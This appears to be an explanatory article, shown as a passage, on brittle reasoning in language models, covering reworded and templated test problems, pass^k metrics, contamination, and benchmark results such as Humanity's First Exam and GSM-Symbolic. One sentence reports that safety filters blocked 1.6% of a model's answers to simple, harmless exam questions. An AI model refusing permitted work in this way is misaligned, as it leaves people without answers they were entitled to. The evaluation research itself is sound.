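# Brittle reasoning in language models: what perturbed and adaptive tests show that average scores do not

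## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be brittle?

A model's reasoning is brittle when the model solves some versions of a problem but fails others that need the same reasoning. Researchers test for brittleness by taking a problem the model solves, changing it in a controlled way, and asking again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements of language models, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers. Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs. The same team found that the strongest models still miss some questions that most people answer in about a minute.

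We use one small problem as the example throughout. Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Cal. Is Amy in front of Cal? Everyone stands in a single line facing the same way, so the answer is yes.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. At higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often, so two tries at the same question can end in different answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used temperature 0 when a model had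 one try at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, so that the tries would vary.

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers. For the example, it might be: Amy is ahead of Bob, Bob is ahead of Cal, so Amy is ahead of Cal. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so it can build on intermediate results. Cobbe and colleagues found early evidence that writing out the steps helps. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) solved 20.6% of their problems when they trained it to write full solutions, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

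Developers now train models to reason at length, and many offer a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) found that on questions like the one about Amy, GPT-5.4 wrote on average about 1,000 tokens of reasoning at low effort and about 2,000 at high effort. A report that a model "fails" a question therefore means little unless it also gives the effort setting and the number of tries.

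### Benchmarks, averages and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a scoring rule. Researchers usually summarize performance on the whole set with a single number called an aggregate score, most often average accuracy. Much of the research on brittleness starts from three sets of mathematics problems.

- **GSM8K:** 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers, each needing two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic.
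- **MATH:** 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, compiled with answers that a program can check.
- **AIME:** the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour paper of 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for top scorers in its earlier contests.

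Scores on these sets have risen faster than almost anyone expected. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH, and did worse when they wrote out steps first. Extending the trend of the time, the team estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%. In 2025, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues) described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that models score too near the top to be told apart. GPT-5 scored 95% on that year's AIME. The same group has since replaced its competition problems with questions from new research papers (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

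Part of a high score may come from contamination, the presence of test problems or close variants of them in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways this happens: web crawlers copy the benchmark's own files; blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions paraphrase the problems; and later rounds of training include similar questions, sometimes because a developer wants a higher place on a leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

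An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests how much leaked benchmark problems can raise scores. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean samples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of the benchmarks themselves. Training on 1.2 million clean samples raised the average to 61.2%, so the leaked problems produced part of that improvement with far less training. Balunovic and colleagues avoid contamination by testing models on competition problems as soon as they are released. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, whose problems had been online for longer.

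### A claim about a family of problems

Even a clean score covers only the problems in the test set, but the claim that a model can reason about order covers a whole family of problems. Here the family is every question governed by the rule for "in front of", whatever the names, the phrasing or the length of the line. Jiang and Zhai define a competent model as one that answers every instance in the family correctly, in every equivalent wording. Because the family is infinite, no finite test can establish competence. A test can only find violations, or fail to find them in the part of the family it covers.

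Brittleness is a pattern of success and failure within such a family. It can look like a lack of ability, but *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes models that fail a task decisively from models whose performance looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. Brittleness can also look like random error, which comes from token sampling.

A tester can distinguish inability, random error and brittleness by repeating questions. Suppose the tester asks a model the question about Amy ten times and a reworded version ten times. A model that cannot do the task will guess, and be right about half the time on both. A model that is right nine times out of ten on each wording makes random errors unrelated to the wording. A model that is right ten times on the first wording but only twice on the second is brittle. Actual models show a mixture of these patterns.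 Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in their test to questions that a model missed on every try, and half to questions that it missed only on some.

A model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question gets full marks on both wordings. Testers therefore also ask whether Cal is in front of Amy, where the correct answer is "no", and balance the two kinds of question.

### Four ways to test the example

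The first three kinds of test each change the problem in one definite respect.

| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Cal. Is Amy in front of Cal? | Yes |
| Answer-preserving rewrite | Bob is behind Amy. Cal is behind Bob. Is Amy in front of Cal? | Yes |
| Logic-changing edit | Amy is in front of Bob. Cal is in front of Bob. Is Amy in front of Cal? | Cannot tell |
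| Larger instance | Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal, and so on down a line of 100 people. Is Amy in front of the last person? | Yes |

An **answer-preserving rewrite** states the same facts differently. If a model reliably solves the original and reliably fails the rewrite, it succeeded on the original partly because of its wording. These rewrites are one kind of logic-preserving variant, which changes names, numbers or wording but keeps the steps of the solution the same. The answer to a logic-preserving variant may differ from the original answer. For example, "Is Cal in front of Amy?" takes the same steps as the original, but the answer is no.

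Rewording test questions can reveal contamination only if contaminated models lose their advantage on the new wording, and two experiments from 2026 gave different results on whether they do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, the same level as the uncontaminated models. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, trained pairs of models in which only one had seen a private fact that settled the answer to a task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original wording and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after paraphrase.

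The two sets of models had most likely memorised different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution from memory, which failed when the problem changed. Singh's models only had to choose among four options by recalling which one went with a given label, and the paraphrase kept that label. So a sharp drop in score after rewording is a sign of memorised text, but a stable score does not rule out contamination.

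**The logic-changing edit** moves one name, and the original method no longer works. Amy and Cal are now both ahead of Bob, but their order relative to each other is unknown. A model that still answers "yes" has probably applied a familiar pattern without checking that it fits. This result is harder to interpret than the last one, because the edited problem calls for different reasoning and the model might be unable to recognise missing information. The failure counts as brittleness only if the model does recognise missing information in other problems of this kind. The tester must also accept "cannot tell" as an answer, since neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

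**The larger instance** keeps the rule and adds people, which can show how far a model's success extends. Jiang and Zhai tested lines of 4 to 1,024 people and found that even strong models were reliable over only part of that range. A failure on a longer line does not by itself show the cause, because the text is also longer and a model may handle the rule correctly but lose track of the names.

**The adaptive test** has no fixed list of questions. It chooses or writes each new problem based on the model's earlier answers. Suppose the model solves the original problem and then a version with a line of 100 people. The next version restates half of the facts using "behind" instead of "in front of", and the model fails. The test then keeps the mixed wording and shortens the line to 50 people, then to 25, until the model succeeds. These few questions locate a failure that requires both a long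 line and mixed wording, a combination that a list written in advance could easily lack. Because the test is designed to find failures, its questions are not a fair sample, and the share the model gets wrong does not estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Where these tests come from

The idea is older than language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) addressed software whose output is hard to check. For example, confirming that a program has found the shortest route through a large network may be as hard as finding that route. They proposed making new tests from ones the program had seemed to pass. If the program gives a length of 34 for the route from c to a, a tester can run it again from a to c. When every link works in both directions, the two lengths must match, so a mismatch reveals an error even if nobody knows the true length.

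Rewording the question about Amy works the same way. If the model gives different answers to two equivalent wordings, at least one answer must be wrong, and no answer key is needed to show it. If the answers agree, both may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues also used the program's previous output to design the next test, which makes their method a precursor of adaptive testing.

Two groups applied related ideas to language in 2020, when most systems were much smaller and did a single task. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, worried about accidental regularities in test data. In one dataset, where the task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appeared in pairs where it did, so a system could gain points just by spotting those words. The group had experts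 make small edits to existing test items that would usually change the right answer, such as replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about the order of two events. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set, and a system passes only if it gets all of them right. Across ten datasets, accuracy was lower on the edited items, by as much as 25%.

Some edits in a contrast set change the method of solution, and others, such as "Is Cal in front of Amy?", change only the answer. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process so that the edits would not be tuned to one model's quirks. Adaptive testing does involve a model in the process, at the risk of such tuning. Gardner and colleagues also acknowledged that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can never confirm an ability.

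The other group, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate statistic makes it hard to see where a model fails or how to fix it. Their method, CheckList, pairs a list of skills with three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple questions aimed at one skill. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, and directional tests make a change that should shift the output in a known direction. The last two types come from metamorphic testing. The group ran CheckList on Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another changed the tool's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" to messages addressed to airlines made the tool rate 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive. In a separate trial, the team behind a similar commercial product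 used CheckList on its own model, which had already been tested extensively and was in use by customers, and found bugs it had not known about.

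## How can a high average score hide unreliable answers?

An average score counts correct answers regardless of which problems they belong to. If a test presents each problem in two wordings, a model that solves half the problems in both wordings and misses the rest scores 50%. A model that solves every problem in only one wording gets the same score. Anyone relying on the answers would find these models very different, because rewording a problem changes only the second model's result.

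### Two models with the same score

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 problems in two versions each, such as the question about Amy and its rewrite with "behind". The model may be right on both versions of a problem, wrong on both, or right on exactly one. Jiang and Zhai label the shares of pairs with these outcomes R, D and U respectively, so R + D + U = 100%. With two versions per problem, R is the model's robust correctness.

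A pair in R adds two right answers out of two, a pair in U adds one, and a pair in D adds none. Averaging over all the pairs gives

mean accuracy = R + U/2.

Invariance is the share of pairs on which the model is right both times or wrong both times, so

invariance = R + D.

Here are two imaginary models with the same mean accuracy.

| | Both right (R) | Both wrong (D) | One right (U) | Mean accuracy | Invariance |
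|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Model B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Model A solves 70 of the 100 problems and fails the other 30, whatever the wording. Its users can learn which problems not to give it. Model B solves every problem in at least one wording but gets 60 of them wrong in another. A user who has seen Model B solve a problem once still doesn't know whether it will solve the same problem in different words.

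Separate scores for the originals and the rewrites would not show the difference, because each model could score 70% on both. Jiang and Zhai prove that the two scores only limit R to a range. The top of the range is the lower of the two scores, and the bottom is their sum minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative). For two scores of 70%, R can be anything from 40% to 70%, and Models A and B are at the two ends. A tester therefore has to keep the answers paired to find R. In their ordering test, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the rewrites, but it got exactly one of the two right in 32.9% of pairs.

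The range is narrower at high scores. A model that scores 95% on both versions must get both right on at least 90% of problems. But the range widens again when the tester requires more right answers per problem. With 16 answers per problem and an average accuracy of 95%, the share of problems with all 16 right could be as low as 20% or as high as 95%.

### Agreement on wrong answers

High invariance is good only if the answers are right. A model that answers "yes" to every question has 100% invariance, even on a test where "yes" is correct only half the time.

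Less extreme cases occur in practice. Jiang and Zhai tested eight models on whether a conclusion follows from a set of if–then rules. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, had the highest invariance, 82.0%, but that figure combines the 55.4% of pairs it got right both times with the 26.6% it got wrong both times.

Chance correction deals with one source of such agreement, a habit of favouring one answer. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability q, whatever the question. Two independent answers will both be "yes" with probability q<sup>2</sup> and both be "no" with probability (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>. The agreement to expect from the habit alone is therefore

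expected agreement = q<sup>2</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>,

and the corrected score is

chance-corrected invariance = (invariance − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A corrected score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the model's habit of favoring one answer would produce. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time, the expected agreement from that habit is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, or 68%. An observed invariance of 68% then corrects to 0, and one of 84% corrects to 0.5.

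The correction can separate models with similar invariance. On questions about lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning effort) had almost the same invariance, 67.3% and 67.0%. Their corrected scores were 0.30 and 0.16, because GPT-5 favoured one answer more strongly. Qwen3.5-9B reached 75.3% invariance on lines of eight people, but its corrected score averaged 0.00 over all the lengths tested.

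The correction is undefined for a model that only ever gives one answer, because the formula then divides zero by zero. It also misses shared errors that don't come from a habit. Suppose a model understood the facts about a line but always took "Is Amy in front of Cal?" to ask whether Cal is in front of Amy. It would get every such question wrong in both versions. But on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, it would still say "yes" exactly half the time and earn a perfect corrected score of 1. A tester therefore still needs R alongside the corrected score.

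### Repeated attempts at one problem

Testers who repeat a question to tell random error from brittleness summarize the attempts with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k are. If a model solves a problem with probability p on every independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k = p<sup>k</sup>.

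For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, the model's chance of success. Over four independent attempts, a model with p = 0.9 has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) but a 66% chance of succeeding every time (pass^4).

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) trace pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools). Each metric suits its original setting, because a programmer who can test ten candidate programs needs only one that works, while a customer who asks an agent to change a booking needs that attempt to succeed.

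Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a problem and gets five right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of those ways leave out the miss. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or one third. In general, with c right answers in n attempts,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Putting 5/6 straight into p<sup>k</sup> gives 48% instead, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overstates pass^k on average. Even the better estimate can flatter a model. Six right answers out of six give a pass^4 of 100%, but a model whose true p is 90% would get six out of six about half of the time.

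pass^k is the chance that a model solves a problem on all k attempts. Testers have to calculate it for each problem before averaging. Suppose one model solves every problem 70% of the time, and another always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but pass^4 is 24% for the first and 70% for the second. Raising the overall accuracy to the fourth power would give 24% for both.

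The difference is just as large for real agents. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on filling in workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks. Each agent attempted each of 45 workpapers eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.2% of its attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 69.2% chance of passing, it would have passed all eight on about 5% of the workpapers. It did so on 44.4%, because its successes were concentrated on particular workpapers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come close to the imaginary models with equal averages. Each passed about 29% of its attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight on 16% of the workpapers and Kimi K3 on none.

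Rankings can also change when agents must succeed on every attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, which requires success on all 20. GPT-5.2 solved 430 of the tasks at least once but only 44 every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell two- to threefold when agents had to succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one.

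An average score can rise while results on many individual tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on 104 banking-support tasks. The mean pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The model improved on 69 tasks, got worse on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since only 46 of the 97 were statistically significant. Still, the higher average doesn't show which tasks a user could rely on before and can't now.

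### Scoring a whole family

The agents in these tests used tools and worked through many steps, so their failures could have had many causes besides faulty reasoning. Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, was designed to measure the same kind of unreliability on short questions without tools. It groups the questions into families of four, and its main measure, family pass^4, combines rewording with repetition. Family pass^4 is the probability that a model answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 right answers. It is calculated by multiplying the pass^4 values of the four questions. The lenient counterpart, family pass@4, is the probability that at least one of the 16 answers is right.

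A single miss can lower family pass^4 far more than it lowers accuracy. Suppose a model attempts each of the four questions six times and misses once in the 24 attempts. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, and its family pass@4 is 100%. The question with the miss has a pass^4 of one third, as in the calculation above, and the other three each have a pass^4 of 1, so family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or one third.

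The distribution of misses matters as much as their number. Four such families with four misses in 96 attempts again have an accuracy of 95.8%. If each family has one miss, family pass^4 averages 33%. If all four misses fall on one question, that question's family scores zero and the other three score 100%, so the average is 75%.

### How the exam was built

The team began with social-media posts that showed new models making elementary errors. They used a pilot set of 500 questions to list 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, sorting lists and following a formatting rule, and then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, answerable without expertise, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five existing models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary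 use.

The team wrote four logic-preserving variants of each original question by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering a picture. In one family, every picture contains coloured lettering. The original question asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, every vowel, and the second consonant. The reasoning is only loosely the same across these questions, because finding the second consonant takes a step that finding the second letter does not.

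Four people then answered each of 315 original questions with pen and paper, without calculators or web searches, and were right 80.3% of the time. The team kept the 251 families whose original question at least three of the four had solved. An audit removed another 115 families because a question was ambiguous, a reference answer was wrong, or a variant had changed the task. After dropping one variant from each remaining family, the team had 136 families and 544 questions. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only.

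People averaged 90.8% on the original questions that the team kept, typically taking about a minute. That is below the 96–98% that the best models reach on single attempts over the whole exam, even though the team had already discarded the questions that people found hardest. The team attributed all the remaining human errors to slips, not to faults in the questions. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human family pass^4. The exam therefore can't show that models are less reliable than people, only that they are less reliable than their averages suggest.

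### What 18 models scored

The team tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, giving each model six attempts at each question. A Gemini model graded the answers. A Claude model then reviewed the answers marked wrong and classified only about 3% of them as possibly right. The table shows results for eight of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four right (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) | Family pass^4 |
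|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

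The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, but that requires only one right answer to any of a family's four questions, so it doesn't mean the models could solve every question. GPT-6.2 Astra's three middle columns are almost equal, so nearly all of its errors came from about 2% of the questions, which it missed repeatedly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's errors were much more random. It solved 83.6% of the questions at least once in four attempts, but only 52.6% on all four attempts.

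Small gaps in accuracy became large gaps in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Part of that gap is unrelated to reasoning, because safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers and refusals count as failures. If refusals and the few answers cut off by a length limit counted as correct, its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

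The 95% margins on family pass^4 are about 4 to 8 points either way, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. More attempts would narrow those margins only partly, because they add no new families. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure is 7.3.

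### Where the misses fall

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right with probability 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%. The top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in fewer families than independent errors would be.

A model's errors could cluster because it misses one question repeatedly or because it does badly on all four questions of a family. Kelly and colleagues report enough to compare the two effects. Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly on 95.6% of single attempts. If all 16 answers in a family (four attempts at each of four questions) were independent, it would get every answer right in 49% of families. Its pass^4, the share of questions it answered correctly on all four attempts, was 93.8%. That figure already reflects repeated misses on the same question, and four independent questions at that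 rate would all be answered correctly every time in 77.4% of families. The observed share was 80.5%. Repeated misses on single questions therefore explain about 29 points of the difference from 49%, and the clustering of errors within families explains about 3. Across the 12 best models, that second effect was between 1.9 and 7.8 points.

Failures cluster in particular families, but mostly because models repeatedly miss one question in the family. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any miss had misses on exactly one question, while the model solved the other three on all six attempts. We would expect a missing skill to cause misses on more of the four questions, so this pattern is much closer to brittleness.

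Different models also tend to get the same question wrong. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models missed the same variant, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions in the family had only 11 wrong answers combined. The original questions were about as hard for the models as the variants, so the failures come from something about the particular question, in many cases the picture, rather than from the rewording.

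### The text questions on their own

The team used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model put the share at 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. A model that can't see which key lies on top of another hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, so the exam reveals less about reasoning than the headline figures suggest.

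The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on the 57 text-only families and 64% to 89% on the 79 families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on both. On text, it fell short of 100% by the equivalent of fewer than two families. The strongest model is therefore not very unreliable on short text questions of this kind, even though the authors chose questions that earlier models had trouble with.

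There is even less evidence on logic, because only two question families, eight questions in all, test logical deduction. People did worse on this skill than on any other, while models almost always solved these questions. The broader category of reasoning and language has 18 families, some with images, and the best score there was 88.9%, with a margin of error from 72% to 100%. A model could have a serious weakness with negation or long chains of inference and still lose very few points on this exam.

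### More reasoning, fewer misses

Raising the reasoning effort improved family pass^4 far more than it improved the average. Between low effort and the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt accuracy rose 2.9 points, from 94.9% to 97.8%, while its family pass^4 rose 18.1 points, from 74.3% to 92.4%. Comparing only the averages would understate how much the extra reasoning helped.

The gains from higher reasoning effort were mostly on text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored only 8.0%, compared with 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

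Two models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, gained nothing measurable from the highest effort setting. One likely reason is that models do very different amounts of reasoning at the "low" setting. Neon wrote about 790 tokens of reasoning per answer at low effort, while Carbon wrote 29.

### Small error rates over a long task

A task with many steps requires many correct answers in a row, even when the model attempts it only once. For example, following a line of 21 people from front to back takes 20 comparisons. If one wrong comparison makes the result wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the accuracy on one comparison raised to the 20th power.

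| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

To finish 95% of such tasks correctly, a model would need to get about 99.74% of the steps right. The difference between 97% and 99% looks trivial on a leaderboard, but a model that gets 97% of the steps right would fail nearly half of the tasks, while one that gets 99% right would fail fewer than a fifth.

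Success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than this calculation predicts. A model that checks its work can correct a wrong step. If errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks will have no errors. But an early mistake can make later steps harder.

The audit test gives a rough comparison with practice, because its graders made about ten checks on each workpaper and passed only those that met every one. Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8% of the checks. If ten checks were independent, that rate would make 65% of its workpapers fully correct, and Huang and colleagues observed 69.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 87.9% of the checks, for which the same calculation predicts 27%, and 27.5% of its workpapers passed.

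## Do models fail when only the names, numbers or wording change?

Kelly and colleagues wrote the variants in Humanity's First Exam by hand, which limited them to a few versions of each question. A program can produce thousands from a symbolic template, which consists of a word problem with blanks for the names and numbers, a list of the values allowed in each blank, and a formula for the answer.

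### A problem with blanks

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a template about a cook who peels r items a minute and sautés them in batches of b, with each batch taking t minutes. The task is to calculate how long she needs for N items.

| Blank | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Name of the cook | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| Items peeled per minute (r) | 4, 5, 6, … 15 |
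| Batch size (b) | 20, 25, 30, … 50 |
| Minutes per batch (t) | 5, 6, 7, … 20 |
| Total items (N) | 60, 70, 80, … 200 |

The formula adds the peeling time to the cooking time:

time = N/r + (N/b) × t.

Suppose Claire has 120 shrimps, peels 6 a minute, and sautés batches of 30 for 10 minutes each. Peeling takes 120/6 = 20 minutes. She needs 120/30 = 4 batches, which take 4 × 10 = 40 minutes, so the total is 20 + 40 = 60 minutes.

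The template also requires that r and b both divide N exactly. Otherwise, the formula could give a wrong answer. With batches of 50, for instance, 120 shrimps make 2.4 batches, so the formula gives 24 minutes of cooking, but a cook would need three batches and 30 minutes. Even with this condition, the number blanks alone allow 2,096 different problems. All of them take the same steps, so they are logic-preserving variants of one another. Changing only the cook's name and the food gives an answer-preserving rewrite.

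Most testers fill the blanks at random, although Mondorf and colleagues search each template for the instance that a given model finds hardest.

### The first large tests

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the MATH benchmark by rewriting 2,060 of its 5,000 test problems as short programs that generate new versions. One original problem puts the seven letters of SIXTEEN in random order and asks for the probability that the two E's are not side by side, which is 5/7. The program for this problem generates a string of 6 to 16 letters containing two E's, and the answer for n letters is (n − 2)/n. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

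The team gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions, so their "functional accuracy" is robust correctness over four versions. GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the original problems but only 10.82% in all four versions. The team called this relative fall, 58% for GPT-4, the reasoning gap. The other models they tested had gaps of up to 80%. GPT-4's fall was steeper on problems that actually changed. Of the 541 problems it solved in all four versions, 239 had no blanks to vary. Excluding those, it solved about 1,060 of the original problems, but only 302 of them in all four versions.

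Random error would also produce a gap, but that gap would keep growing as new versions were added. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would have a gap of 20% with one new version, 36% with two and 49% with three. Srivastava and colleagues found instead that the gap was close to its final size with one new version and barely grew after the second. Models therefore failed most of the lost problems consistently once the details changed.

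One explanation for these failures is that models memorised answers. The benchmark's answer key contains mistakes. For example, it gives x = 1 as the only solution of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, when x = −2 also works. The team found models whose answers matched faulty entries in the key, and these matches disappeared on new versions of the problems with correct keys.

Another explanation is that the new versions were harder or badly formed. The team used a simple prompt that did not ask for worked steps, and expected better prompting to shrink the gap. Some generated numbers had more than ten digits. One published program describes a spinner with "four equal sections" but can add extra labels, which makes the question contradictory. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions of that problem. The team took this as a sign that GPT-4's answer to the original had been spurious, but "no solution"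 may have been a reasonable answer to the new versions.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024. They made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, at temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it, and began each prompt with eight worked examples. The table shows some of their results, including those from a further test that added an irrelevant clause to each problem.

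| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Several small models scored 6 to 12 points lower when both names and numbers changed. GPT-4o's score dropped almost not at all, and two of the models in the table did slightly better. Changing only the names left scores close to those on the original questions, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were imitating solution steps from their training data rather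 than reasoning logically.

### Was the drop real?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance and harder arithmetic could explain much of this. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, and Phi-3.5-mini's average on the new versions, 82.1%, falls inside that range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formulas for error bars understate the uncertainty on benchmarks this small.

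The spread between sets is also about what chance would produce. If a model had an independent 82.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini's actual scores.

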